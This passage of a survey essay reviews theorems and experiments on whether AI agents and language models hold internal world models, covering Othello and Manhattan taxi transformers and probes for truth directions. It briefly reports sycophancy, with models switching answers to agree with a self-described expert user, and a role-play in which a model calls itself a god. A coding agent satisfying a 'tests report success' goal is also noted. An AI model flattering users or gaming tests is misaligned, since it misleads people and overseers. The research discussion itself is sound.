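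The guarantee is much weaker for rare events. With P = 0.01, n = 101 and δ = 0, the error limit is about 0.014, which is larger than the probability itself. A hatch that opens once in a hundred pulls has about a 60% chance of staying shut for all 50 pulls, so a perfect agent would make the same choices as if the hatch were welded shut. The large limit is therefore not just the result of a loose bound. Guaranteeing an error of at most 0.001 requires goals nearly 20,000 sub-goals deep. A very capable agent could therefore model ordinary events well without modeling rare ones at all.

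A second theorem shows that if agents are perfect at goals they must reach in a single step, their choices put no limits on any transition probability. Such an agent only has to pick the best action, which it can do without estimating how likely the action is to work. In the proof, Richens and colleagues consider a world where all actions have the same effects, so every choice is optimal whatever the probabilities are.

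They also tried a simplified version of the recipe on agents in a randomly generated world with 20 states and five actions. For goals of depth 50, the average error fell from 0.157 for agents trained on 500 random steps to 0.034 for agents trained on 10,000. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem did not apply to them, but the recipe still worked. These agents planned with an explicit model that they had learned from experience, so the experiment showed that the recipe can find an existing model but did not test whether an agent built without one would develop it.

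### Agents that guess or cannot see everything

The original theorem assumes that the agent never acts at random. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removes this assumption. The extended theorem requires a failure rate below one half, because an agent that tosses a coin between the red and green buttons always does at least half as well as the best agent, yet its choices carry no information. The error limit is also looser. For a perfect agent, even odds and 50 attempts, it rises from 0.07 to about 0.11.

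Cifuentes also shows that simpler goals are enough to reveal the probability, by having the agent choose between pairs of streaks. For example, if the hatch opens with probability 0.3, it is about as likely to open three times in a row as to stay shut ten times in a row. For agents that don't act at random, the error shrinks faster as the goals get longer.

The theorem still holds when the agent sees its environment only partly, or not at all. Cifuentes explains that this is less impressive than it sounds, because the goals still refer to the true states, so an agent can achieve one without ever finding out that it has. After the first choice, the agent can do as well as possible by moving at random until it reaches the lever. The result fails if the goals refer to what the agent observes. A coding agent with the goal "make the program correct" would need to predict how the program behaves,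 but one with the goal "make the tests report success" might only need to predict the tests.

Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, proves "selection theorems", which derive facts about an agent's internals from its performance. They assume only that the agent's failure rate is low on average, which is more realistic than assuming it is low on every goal. One theorem concerns memory. Suppose two histories end with the same observation, but an event has a 90% chance of happening after one and a 10% chance after the other. An agent whose memory merges the two histories has to bet the same way after both. It will win half its bets when it could have won 90%, a failure rate of about 0.44. An agent with a low average failure rate therefore can't often merge histories like these.

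The agent may still remember much less than one would expect. Nayebi defines an agent's predictive state as the full list of probabilities it should give to future observations under each possible course of action. Even perfect betting does not always reveal this list. If a hidden coin makes every future signal a 0 with probability 0.6 or 0.9, the best policy in either case is to bet on 0, so two agents could behave identically and perfectly in these two worlds even though the correct predictions differ.

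The outsider can recover the missing numbers by offering the agent a choice between each event and a series of lotteries with known odds. If the agent prefers the event to a 55% lottery but not to a 65% one, it expects the event with a probability of roughly 55% to 65%. With ten evenly spaced lotteries and a perfect agent, the typical error is at most 0.05. But this works because the agent needs to know more to choose well on the new bets. In Nayebi's theorems, good performance guarantees only the structure that the agent's tasks test.

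Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026), in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, prove a related result about agents that must work out which of several environments they are in. They also tested it in a small maze with a fork, where the "up" and "down" controls were swapped in half the runs. A network without memory reached the target 19% of the time, less than the 50% it could have achieved by guessing, because contradictory training from the two conditions kept it from settling on a choice. Networks with memory succeeded 75–88% of the time.

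When the networks first reached the fork, a probe of their internal states could not detect whether the controls were swapped. After they had tried one arm and come back, the probe was right at least 97% of the time for the networks with memory and at chance for the one without. This is a clear but tiny example of states that change with evidence. Yamin and colleagues stress that telling two environments apart requires less than having a model of either. Their proof that someone could decode such a model from memory also assumes that the memory can be used to predict success on a set of extra goals.

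### Where the theorems stop short of counterfactuals

Even a perfect model of what each action does can leave counterfactual questions unanswered. Nayebi demonstrates this with two worlds that each contain a hidden coin showing 0 or 1. In the first, the outcome is whatever the coin shows, regardless of the agent's action. In the second, action A gives what the coin shows and action B gives the opposite. In both worlds each action produces a 1 exactly half the time, so an agent could not tell them apart by experimenting. But if the agent takes action A and gets a 1, taking B instead would have given a 1 in the first world and a 0 in the second.

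The agent's model is complete for interventions but cannot determine counterfactuals. For those, it would also need to represent how the hidden coin and each action together determine the outcome. The exception is a world without chance, where a model of what actions do also determines what would have happened.

The theorems don't extend to the strictest kind of what-if reasoning, so evidence for that has to come from elsewhere. They are still relevant to counterfactual richness, because Stafiniak's criterion also covers inference about situations that are merely new, and a model of transition probabilities supports much of that inference. For example, an agent with such a model can in principle plan for a goal that nobody has ever given it.

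### How far this applies to language models

It is hard to say what the "states" would be for a chatbot. The recipe depends on returning to the same state many times, but if the state is the text so far, it never recurs, because each new token makes the text longer. If the state is the situation in the world, the model gets information about it only through text, and the situation changes in ways that no fixed set of probabilities captures. Nobody can calculate δ for most real tasks, because nobody knows how well the best possible agent would do at them. Current systems' performance on long tasks makes the assumptions more plausible than they were a few years ago, but only as an approximation.

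The theorem about single-step goals does not exclude language models just because they produce one token at a time. The agent in that theorem reveals only its favourite action, whereas a language model gives a probability for every possible next token, so its output is already a predictive model of text. It is still unclear whether the network also contains a model of the things the text describes.

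*Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to addressing language models. It proves that an agent that can carry out instructions given in language, such as picking up a block, must have a partial world model, which covers the states and actions that matter for those instructions. It is more plausible that a chatbot has a partial model than a complete model of its environment. The paper also reports that using a large language model directly as a full world model in planning is inefficient and inaccurate.

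Even if the assumptions held exactly, the theorems would show only that the information is in the policy, the mapping from histories and goals to actions. Richens and colleagues state that they do not show that the agent uses a model to plan. A lookup table could meet every requirement of their proof. Their 20-state world has 2,000 combinations of state, action and outcome. A table with 50 entries for each combination, plus directions for getting from any state to any other, would have about 100,000 entries and would make all the right choices. The outsider could recover an accurate world model from it, even though the table lacks counterfactual richness.

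Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, find much the same for an agent with a single fixed goal. They study ordinary reward maximisation because they consider the goals in the original theorem unnatural. If every environment is equally likely beforehand, the best policy carries exactly n log₂ m bits of information about the environment, where n is now the number of states and m the number of actions. For 20 states and five actions, that is about 46 bits, the amount needed to write down one action for each state. Harwood and colleagues also make no claim about the form the information takes.

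Limited storage is still a good reason to expect more than a lookup table. Cifuentes points out that the number of possible goals grows doubly exponentially with depth, so no physical device could store an answer for each. A network that handled a large and varied share of them would almost have to compute its answers from something more compact. This argument depends on limited storage and on how varied the system's successes are, and neither is part of the theorem.

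The memory results have a similar gap when applied to a transformer. They require an agent to distinguish histories that call for different bets, but a transformer can consult the whole text in its context window, where a word-for-word transcript already keeps those histories distinct. A model could therefore meet the requirement without keeping a running record of where the key is or which files have changed. The results constrain a system more when it has to compress a long history into short notes.

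The theorems also apply to the whole system that makes the choices, which in deployment includes its tools. If an agent plans deliveries by querying a traffic simulator, its policy contains a model of the traffic, but most of that model may be in the simulator, not the network. Failure does not prove that a system lacks an accurate model, since it may have one and plan badly with it. The theorems therefore support the first step on the scale for counterfactual richness, that information is present, for systems that are general and competent enough. They give less support for accuracy-responsiveness, because the main theorem assumes a world whose probabilities never change, so the agent never has to revise what it has learned.

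## Experiments on small transformers trained in fully known worlds

The theorems leave open what form a model's information takes. To find out, researchers have to compare a network's internal states with the truth, but nobody can write down the truth about everything in a large model's training text. Some researchers therefore train small transformers on the moves of a board game or the turns of a taxi. They know the position of the discs or the taxi at every step, so they can check whether an internal state matches it, change that state, and see whether the model's next move changes accordingly.

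### Othello

In Othello, two players place discs on an eight-by-eight board and flip the opponent's discs by trapping them in a line. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a transformer on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each game was a list of squares such as E3, D3, C5, and the data included no description of the board or rules. The network's top prediction for the next move was illegal 0.01% of the time. Another network, trained on data that excluded every game starting with one of the four possible openings, still made errors just 0.02% of the time, which shows that the network had not simply memorised games.

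Li and colleagues could read the board from the activations with a probe that was itself a small neural network, but linear probes did badly. That neural probe might have been computing the board from the list of moves. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, largely removed this doubt by changing the labels. The transformer encodes each disc as "mine" or "yours", relative to the player whose turn it is, rather than as black or white. With these labels, a linear probe classified up to 99.6% of squares correctly.

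Both teams also edited the network's internal representation of the board. Nanda and colleagues flipped a disc by adding the "mine" direction for that square to the residual stream at each layer. This reduced the average number of errors in the network's predictions from 2.7 to 0.1, scored against the legal moves on the altered board. Li and colleagues' edits worked even for boards that no legal game can produce. The training data could not have included such boards, so this is evidence that the network's board representation supports inference about new situations.

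In *LLMs and World Models, Part 2*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell describes a rival interpretation. In 2024 a group of student researchers concluded that the network had learned a "bag of heuristics", meaning many rules that each cover a small part of the board. One neuron seemed to apply the rule that if a player has just taken A4, and discs occupy B4 and C4, then B4, C4 and D4 are now "yours". Such rules sometimes fail or contradict one another, but together they almost always give the right board. Mitchell accepts that the network uses its board state but doubts that the state is abstract, because rules this specific would not easily adapt to a ten-by-ten board.

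The two readings are compatible, since the students were explaining how the network computes the board and the edits show how it uses the result. But Nanda and colleagues also found evidence of shortcuts. Late in the game, the network often computes the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where it completes the board. The basic result also holds in other networks. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello, including Llama-2 and Qwen2.5, and recovered the board layout with up to 99% accuracy.

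### A taxi model with a tangled map

Manhattan is a harder test because the model has to learn thousands of places and how they connect. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on taxi rides through a map of 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each ride consisted of an origin, a destination and a series of compass directions such as "N", "NW" and "E". Some models learned from the shortest routes, but the most accurate learned from 91 million random walks, which wander through the streets to the destination.

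The random-walk model proposed a legal turn about 99% of the time. But Vafa and colleagues show that many wrong models could pass this test, using a version of Connect Four with a grid 1,000 rows high. A program that has no information about the board and picks one of the seven columns at random will nearly always make a legal move, because columns are rarely full.

They therefore tried to draw the map that the taxi model's routes implied. They used real streets where they could and added a false one only when a route required it. The resulting map had streets labelled northwest that ran east, and streets that would have needed flyovers. To check whether a few random errors could explain this, they added errors at the same rate to routes from the true map, and the map drawn from those routes was much more accurate.

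Detours also reduced the share of valid routes, which fell from 99% to 51% when the researchers replaced three quarters of the model's turns with the legal turn it rated least likely. In a third test, they took two routes that had reached the same intersection and had the same destination, and checked whether the model allowed the same continuations after both. It did so only about half the time. Vafa and colleagues concluded that their models were very far from recovering the real street map.

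### The map inside the model

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (September 2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the same random-walk model's internal activations and found an accurate map. To get a feature for each intersection, they averaged the activations over many rides through it and subtracted the average over all intersections. To locate the taxi on a new ride, they checked which feature best matched the current activations. At layer 18 of 48, this gave the right intersection at least 90% of the time for 99.6% of intersections.

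They then "teleported" the taxi. For example, a taxi one block west of its destination should go east. If the researchers subtract the feature for its current intersection and add the feature for the intersection one block south of the destination, a model that uses this information should choose north instead. In 200 such scenes, the model made the move appropriate to the new position 93% of the time, compared with 0% without an edit and 8% when the researchers used the features of random intersections. Across a larger set of scenes, the edit worked more than half the time for 94% of the intersections they could test.

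Teleportation shows that the model uses its location, but a map must also contain the streets. To test for streets, Beckmann and colleagues inserted an intersection's feature into a prompt whose other states they had replaced with averages, so that it described no particular ride. They then gave the model a move, such as "N", and measured which of 4,516 intersection features grew most. The correct next intersection ranked first for 76.6% of streets and in the top five for 93.3%. In a separate test on ordinary rides, linear probes identified where a legal move would lead 89.2% of the time, even for moves that the taxi did not take. The probes show only that this information is present, while the insertion test shows that the network computes the outcome of an action from a position it was not in, which is the simplest form of what-if inference.

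The model also has what Beckmann and colleagues call a goal compass, a circular pattern of activation that encodes the direction of the destination. They could read this direction with a median error of 18.1 degrees. When they set the compass to a direction they chose, the taxi followed it over the next 12 moves, again with a median error of 18.1 degrees. Removing the compass left at least 99.5% of moves legal but reduced the share of long trips that reached the destination from 94% to 23%. The model therefore has separate mechanisms for finding legal turns and for choosing useful ones.

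Beckmann and colleagues argue that the model meets the structural-correspondence standard because its internal map matches the city and the model uses that map. Their case is good for intersections and streets but incomplete for geographical layout, since they read latitude and longitude from the features but did not show that the model uses those coordinates.

### How an accurate map produced illegal turns

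The 4,516 intersection features share a small part of the activation space. Most of their variation fits into 244 of the model's 1,600 dimensions, so the features overlap, and the average angle between a feature and its nearest neighbour is only 48 degrees. Activating one feature therefore partly activates others. If w is the strength of the signal for the true intersection and θ is the angle to a wrong one, the wrong feature reads

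w cos θ + noise.

A neighbouring intersection overtakes the true one when the noise exceeds w(1 − cos θ), where w is the signal strength. When θ is 48 degrees, the true intersection leads its neighbour by about 130 at a signal strength of 400, but by only about 66 at a strength of 200. At the lower strength, half as much noise can make the model act as though the taxi were somewhere else.

Most of these mistakes don't immediately lead to an illegal turn. Intersections with the same legal moves tend to have similar features, which Beckmann and colleagues call "affordance packing", so a turn that is legal at the mistaken intersection is usually legal at the real one. An illegal turn becomes likely when the signal is so weak that a less similar feature can become the strongest. In about a quarter of the illegal turns, the correct feature was still the strongest, but other active features added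 enough support for an illegal turn that the model chose it.

The signal weakens most when the taxi has made at least 60 moves and is still at least 20 moves from its destination. This situation made up only 0.1% of states in training. Vafa and colleagues drew their map from longer trips, with a median distance of 32 moves compared with 9 in training. When Beckmann and colleagues generated similar trips, this situation made up 5.4% of the states but accounted for 57% of the rides that left the street map. The earlier control scattered errors at random, so it could not detect this pattern.

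The failures on the test with two routes to the same intersection have a similar explanation, as they came mainly from the difficulty of the rest of the trip. The model located the taxi correctly after both routes in all 146 pairs that Beckmann and colleagues inspected, including the 94 that failed the test. When they kept the routes fixed and moved the destination farther away, the score fell from 0.98 to 0.17.

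The researchers repaired the signal by adding the correct intersection's feature after every move. The share of long trips that stayed on real streets rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, eliminating about two thirds of the failures. The success rate in their version of the detour test rose from 63% to 72%. This is strong evidence that the map was usable and that the model often failed to track its position on it. But the researchers supplied the correct position themselves, so the experiment does not show that the model can repair its own signal. More than a quarter of the detour rides also still failed.

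The model can sometimes recover from errors in tracking its position. It continually updates its estimate of where it is from its recent positions. When the representation of a wrong intersection becomes the most active, the correct one becomes the most active again within five moves about two thirds of the time. This is a modest form of accuracy-responsiveness, but redundant records of past positions could produce it without any part of the network detecting an error.

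### Maps and good directions can come apart

An observer who saw only the illegal turns would reasonably have concluded that the model had no proper map. The results therefore weaken any argument that a model lacks a representation just because it makes mistakes. They equally weaken the inference from a good representation to good performance. Beckmann and colleagues also studied two smaller random-walk models with similarly accurate maps. These lost track of their position less often and succeeded in about 78% of detour rides, compared with 63% for the large model. The smaller models had gone through the training data six times instead of once, which may explain the difference.

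Finding good routes also does not prove that a model has an internal map. The model that Vafa and colleagues trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route on 97% of new trips. But when Beckmann and colleagues applied the same decoding method to it, they could reliably identify only 12.7% of intersections, and the model failed every detour ride. The original verdict looks right for this model. This result also makes the positive result more credible, because it shows the method does not find an accurate map in every network.

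The shortest-route model also shows why probe results need to be checked with interventions. A linear probe located the taxi 92% of the time, but edits along the probe's directions produced the expected move only 20.5% of the time, so much of the information the probe decoded had little influence on the model's moves.

### Carrying what was learned to a new task

Whether a model uses a state for the task it was trained on is a limited test of richness. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test of whether models carry their knowledge of a world over to other tasks, called an inductive bias probe. An inductive bias is the kind of pattern a learner tends to adopt when the data leave several possibilities open. Unlike an ordinary probe, the test involves training the model further and observing how it generalises.

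For Othello, they gave every board position a random label of 0 or 1, trained the model on 100 labelled examples, and repeated this with 100 sets of labels. A model that generalises by board position should give the same label to two move sequences that lead to the same position. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative, a transformer already trained on Othello scored 0.70 for treating identical boards alike and 0.62 for telling different boards apart. An untrained transformer scored 0.71 and 0.84, so learning Othello had not made the model more likely to generalise by board position.

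The models were more likely to confuse two boards if the same moves were legal on both. Vafa and colleagues take this as evidence that the models rely on a coarser state than the board. Beckmann and colleagues interpret it more mildly, because affordance packing produces a similar tendency in a taxi model that can still tell individual intersections apart. Learning Othello also helped with some new tasks. The transformer with Othello training correctly judged which colour had more discs 96% of the time, compared with 75% for one trained from scratch.

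The result for planets was worse. Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems, and it predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly. They then trained it further to predict the gravitational force on each planet and searched for the formula that best fitted its answers. Under Newton's law, the force is proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance between them. They instead found a different, nonsensical formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and some of the formulas did not involve distance. When they ran the same search on the answers of a simple method given the true masses and positions, they recovered Newton's law every time.

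Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, attribute part of this failure to how the model's data was encoded. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 separate tokens, so the model began training with no information that token 3,500 lies next to token 3,501. It learned this order only roughly, so a circular orbit became a fuzzy cloud in its internal space, and the model could hardly compute gravity without accurate distances.

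Liu and colleagues trained new transformers on continuous coordinates, adding noise to keep small errors from building up. When a model could use the last 100 positions, a linear probe recovered the dimensions of the orbit's ellipse almost perfectly and the force less well. When it could use only the last two, the reverse was true. The first model's method resembles Kepler's description of the shape of orbits, and the second's resembles Newton's explanation of what produces them. The Kepler-like model also made better long-range predictions.

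This matters for counterfactual richness because the two kinds of model should make different predictions when something unusual happens. If a collision knocked a planet off course, an ellipse fitted to its old path would give wrong predictions, but a rule for computing force from the current position would still apply. Liu and colleagues expect Newton-like models to generalise better in such cases, but they did not test this. They also only read the quantities out with probes, which does not show that the models use them.

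Vafa and colleagues ran a small version of the force test on three large models of 2025: OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received a planet's positions at 450 times and the size of the force at ten of them, and had to predict the remaining force values. Most of the answers were poor. The result shows that these models did not spontaneously apply the law of gravitation, which they could certainly have stated. It is weak evidence about the models of late 2026, because the prompt did not mention that the numbers were forces, the test covered only five solar systems, and much stronger models have since replaced all three.

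### Language models trained to plan

*A Close Look At World Model Recovery in Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners* (Emami, Qiang and Graf, 2026) studies a case between these purpose-built networks and frontier models. The researchers took an ordinary language model, a version of Google's Gemma 2 with nine billion parameters, and trained it further on planning in two worlds. In one, the model had to rearrange three to five blocks into a given stack, moving one at a time. In the other, it had to deliver packages by plane. Some copies of the model learned from the shortest plans and others from random sequences of valid actions. After training, nearly all of the copies' plans for new problems of the same size worked.

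Linear probes could detect almost perfectly whether a proposed action was valid. They could also detect whether the robot arm was empty, but they did poorly at identifying which block was on top of which, a fact that seems essential for stacking blocks. The model may encode this fact in a form that a linear probe misses, or it may stack blocks without representing the full state. Emami and colleagues suggest that an imbalance in the probes' training examples could also explain the difference in accuracy.

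The researchers also tested the models' outputs by checking how often a model gave every valid next action a higher probability than every invalid one. Models trained on random sequences did so in about 80% of test plans, while those trained on the shortest plans did so in less than 10%, although the probes worked equally well on both groups' activations. The second group may still have had the information, because their training rewarded them for producing the best action and gave them no reason to assign much probability to other valid ones.

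With six to ten blocks, the models trained on ordinary random sequences never reached the goal. Those trained on the shortest plans reached it 59% of the time with six blocks and 6% with ten. The probes for valid actions remained accurate throughout, so, as in the taxi model, the information was still present when performance collapsed. But Emami and colleagues did not edit the states, so nobody has shown that the model was using the information in the first place. Their study reaches only the first step on the scale for richness, whereas the Othello and taxi experiments reach the second and, for unfamiliar boards and positions, part of the third.

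### How far the results reach

These experiments show that a transformer can acquire a usable internal map just by learning to predict the next token. Whether frontier models have done the same probably depends partly on their training data. The most accurate maps came from training on random moves, which cover a small world evenly. Models trained on expert Othello games or shortest routes did worse. In Li and colleagues' experiment, for instance, the network trained on championship games made illegal predictions 5.17% of the time. Human text resembles those games and routes in that people write with a purpose. But frontier models learn from far more varied data and are also trained to solve problems, so they may not share the small models' failures.

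The methods are also hard to scale up. Beckmann and colleagues could compute a feature for every intersection because they had a complete list of intersections and knew which one the taxi was at. No such list exists for the subjects people discuss with a chatbot, so researchers have to rely on outputs, which can mislead in the same way as the taxi's routes. In 2024 Vafa and colleagues gave GPT-4 puzzles about how three people were seated. It solved every puzzle that had a single answer, but when two sets of clues left the same arrangements open, it often gave different answers about which further clues were possible. Researchers cannot tell from the outputs alone whether GPT-4 represented the possibilities wrongly or represented them correctly and then misused them.

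The worlds are too simple to test accuracy-responsiveness. Othello's rules never change, and neither do the streets in the taxi data. A forced detour moves the taxi somewhere unexpected, but the model's vocabulary consists of places and directions, so there is no way to tell it that a street has closed. These models can update their position on a map, but testing whether a model can revise the map itself when it receives evidence that the map is wrong requires a system that can be told about the change.

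## Reading information out of language models' internal states

Researchers have no complete list of what a general language model's activations might represent, so they choose one property at a time, such as whether a sentence is true, and train a probe to detect it.

### Training and checking a probe

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, use the standard procedure. They give a model true and false sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France" and record the residual stream at the final full stop, because by then attention can have gathered information from the whole sentence. At each layer they look for the weights w that best predict the true and false labels from the activation h:

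probability that the sentence is true = σ(w · (h − μ)).

Here μ is the average activation across the training sentences, and σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. Training adjusts w and leaves the language model unchanged. The weights in w define a direction in activation space, and the further a sentence's activation lies along it, the higher the probability the probe assigns to the sentence being true.

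The usual score for such a probe is the AUROC, the chance that the probe ranks a random true sentence above a random false one. A score of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 0 means the probe ranks every pair the wrong way round.

An activation contains thousands of numbers, so a probe trained on a few hundred sentences can easily find a direction that fits their labels by accident. Researchers guard against this by testing the probe on new sentences, preferably about other topics or with a different structure. They can also train a second probe on shuffled labels. If the second probe also scores well, the method is fitting labels that have no real connection to the sentences.

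Neither check detects whether the information was already obvious in the input. For example, a probe could probably detect the word "not" in almost any network's activations, but this would not show what the network had computed. Researchers can check for this by trying to predict the property from the input alone, or from the activations of a network with random weights.

### Possible, impossible and nonsensical events

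*Is This Just Fantasy?* (Lepori, Hu and colleagues, 2025) looked for four categories of event in 11 open models with up to 13 billion parameters (adjustable weights). The categories were commonplace (chilling a drink with ice), unusual (with snow), impossible (with fire) and nonsensical (with yesterday).

They used matched sentences that Hu, Sosa and Ullman had written for *Shades of Zero* (2025), such as "Someone baked a cake inside a freezer" and "Someone baked a cake inside a sigh". For each pair of categories, they subtracted one sentence's activation from its partner's and averaged the differences over many sentence pairs. To classify two new sentences, they checked which sentence's activation lay further along the resulting vector.

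The new sentences came from other datasets and often broke different rules. For example, the original impossible events violated physical laws, while some of the new ones violated biological laws. In models with at least two billion parameters, the vectors distinguished every pair of categories tested at least as well as the probability the model gave each sentence. They also did better than random directions. *Do AI language models ‘understand’ the real world?*, a Brown University news report on the study, reports an accuracy of roughly 85% even for the closest categories, such as improbable and impossible events, where guessing would give 50%.

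In some test pairs, the less plausible sentence contained the word more closely associated with the context. For example, "microscope" is a more likely word than "traveler" in a sentence about scientific research, but only a traveler could fund the research. Sentence probabilities systematically favoured the wrong sentence in such pairs, and the vectors did not. This is good evidence that the vectors capture more than word association. Hu, Sosa and Ullman used simpler sentences and found that output probabilities could also separate the categories, so the vectors have an advantage mainly when word association and plausibility conflict.

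Results for models with fewer than two billion parameters were mixed. When Lepori and colleagues followed one model through its training, the vectors for nonsense became reliable first, and the vector separating improbable from impossible events became reliable last. Young children also struggle with this distinction.

The researchers then tested whether the vectors could predict disagreement among people. They measured each sentence's position along three of the vectors and fitted a formula that converted these positions into the share of people who chose each category, always leaving out the sentence they were predicting. In one dataset, 53% of people said that someone could stay awake for five days, and the prediction from one model's activations was 67%. For cleaning a cloud, the human figure was 5% and the prediction from activations was 9%, while a formula based on sentence probability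 predicted 57%. Brown University quotes Lepori as saying that the models also assigned roughly 50% where people split evenly. But the percentages come from a formula fitted to human answers, so they show that the activations contain information about which cases people find unclear and don't measure the model's own confidence.

This study provides the most direct evidence that language models encode what is possible as well as what is actual. That is one ingredient of counterfactual richness, because a system that reasons about unreal situations needs some way to tell a rare event from one that would require different laws of nature. But classifying events by whether they are possible is much easier than reasoning from them. A model could classify fire chilling a drink as impossible without being able to work out what else would change in a world where it happened.

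### What truth directions track

Marks and Tegmark reported in *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) that truth directions emerge as models grow, and that larger models represent truth more abstractly, in a way that applies across topics and sentence structures. Later work found many exceptions, including the failures on negated sentences that Herrmann and Levinstein described.

Poulis and colleagues found where in the network those failures arise. In Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, a probe trained on plain statements about cities was nearly perfect from layer 4, but between layers 4 and 10 it scored about 0 on negated versions of the same statements. A probe that detected whether the city and country belong together would behave this way, since "Paris is not in France" pairs them correctly but is false. By the middle layers, the probe classified both kinds of sentence well. The information therefore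 seems to correspond more closely to truth as the computation proceeds, so examining a single layer can easily mislead researchers.

The truth of a statement could be decoded only from the later layers when checking it took more work, such as working out whether exactly two of five listed cities are in Germany or whether a sum is correct. The researchers conclude that truth directions are reliable mainly for recalled facts.

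Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, tested a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B. Probes trained on one kind of truth, such as definitions, worked well on others, including logic and facts about fictional worlds, but failed on flattery. To test flattery, the researchers asked the model science questions, then asked again on behalf of a user who claimed expertise and preferred a different answer. Probes trained on the other kinds of truth scored only about 0.55 at detecting when the model had switched its answer to agree with the user.

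A probe trained on all the subjects together did well on each of them. So a general truth direction exists, and training on a single subject may fail to find it. The direction may play little part in producing the model's answers, though, because pushing activations along it made those answers slightly worse.

When a probe fails on new material, the cause could be either the probe or the model's representation. To tell which, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, trained a new probe for each kind of altered text. They added typos to statements, translated them into French and Spanish, and rearranged them into the word order used by Yoda in *Star Wars*. In ten models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, true and false statements became harder to separate as the text became less like typical training data. This happened even for questions that the model answered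 correctly in their usual form.

Some of the loss may have occurred because the text had become hard to understand, especially with heavy typos. The result still counts against richness in these models, because a representation that supports inference in new situations should at least persist when the same fact is worded differently.

### When the definition of truth changes

Some sentences are neither true nor false in the ordinary sense. "The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean" is true only in a cartoon, and "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates" uses made-up names. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2025) reports that probes that classify sentences only as true or false partly detect features that happen to accompany truth, and that a probe with a third category for sentences that are neither generalised better.

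*Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Maynard and colleagues, 2025) uses that three-way probe to test how far the probe's boundary around true statements moves when the definition of "true" changes. The researchers relabelled fictional or made-up statements as true, retrained the probe and counted how many genuine truths it no longer classified as true. Across 21 open models, the median share of truths lost was below 2% for city locations, 4% for medical facts and 8% for word definitions.

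They also tested the models' answers by putting 100 of the same statements at the start of a prompt and then asking about a real fact. After reading about made-up places, the typical model rejected just over half of the facts about cities that it had previously accepted. After reading about fictional places, it rejected 17% to 27% of them, depending on which fictional statements the prompt contained.

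In the probe test, each model read every sentence by itself, and the researchers changed only the labels, so the activations stayed the same. The small losses show that true sentences form a distinct group that is hard to blur by relabelling. The test does not show what happens to the activations when a prompt is full of strange claims, so it does not support the conclusion that the models' internal states stay stable while their answers change.

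In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) first measured activations during an exchange in which a user declares "opposite day" and the model gives false answers. After a few turns, false answers lay on the "factual" side of the direction they had found. A direction that flips so easily might only track which answer the model is likely to give, so the researchers included opposite-day prompts when fitting a new direction, to separate whether an answer is true from whether the model is likely to give it.

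They then replayed longer conversations to Gemma 3 27B, including one in which the assistant praises the spiritual power of chakras and ends up describing itself as a god. The improved direction still worked for general science questions, but it flipped for questions about the conversation's topic. In a scripted argument about whether the model is conscious, it flipped back and forth depending on which side the model was playing. Science-fiction stories that the prompt clearly presented as fiction had much less effect. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the activations adapt to the role the model is playing.

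This counts against accuracy-responsiveness, because the conversation about chakras changed the state without providing evidence for its claims. In Friedman and Duede's terms, such a state looks more like an acceptance than a belief. In *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024), Schouten and colleagues found that supporting and contradicting premises move a sentence's representation along truth directions, but that irrelevant context also has a sizeable effect. The models tested therefore partly meet the second step for responsiveness, since evidence in the prompt changes their states, but context that should make no difference changes them too.

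### Causal answers that a probe can read and the model does not give

In *Causal Tongue-Tie*, Ding and Zhang (2026) studied questions whose premises contradict common sense, such as that smoking prevents lung cancer. They trained a probe on questions where the evidence and common sense agree, then applied it to 80 questions where they conflict. In eight models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, the probe recovered the answer supported by the evidence in at least 96.9% of cases. The models' own yes-or-no answers were right only 35% to 52.5% of the time, and the largest models did no better than the smallest.

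A probe trained on shuffled labels did much worse than the one trained on the real labels, and always answering "no" would have scored 52.5%. The gap also appeared in all five rewordings that Ding and Zhang tried. If the gap is real, a model can answer a what-if question wrongly even when it encodes the relevant information, and tests that score only answers will miss that information.

But the probe may not have been detecting the result of causal reasoning. It was already 96.9% accurate on the model with half a billion parameters, which suggests that the information may be easy to read from the prompt's wording. Ding and Zhang acknowledge that the correct label partly coincides with the format of the question, and that a probe trained on one wording averaged only 67% accuracy on others. They also ran a better-controlled test on a 14-billion-parameter model, with prompts that distinguished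 direct causes from common causes and mere correlations. Both the probe and the model's answers were right every time, so this test supports the claim that the information can be decoded, but it doesn't reproduce the gap between the probe's accuracy and the model's.

Scores also depended heavily on how the question was asked. One seven-billion-parameter model scored 26% with ordinary yes-or-no questions and 99% when it chose between two arrows showing opposite causal directions. Choosing a direction differs slightly from judging whether one thing causes another, but the result suggests that the low scores were partly due to the answer format. In most of the tests, models also had to answer immediately, whereas current frontier models usually reason in writing first.

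### Decodable values that do no work

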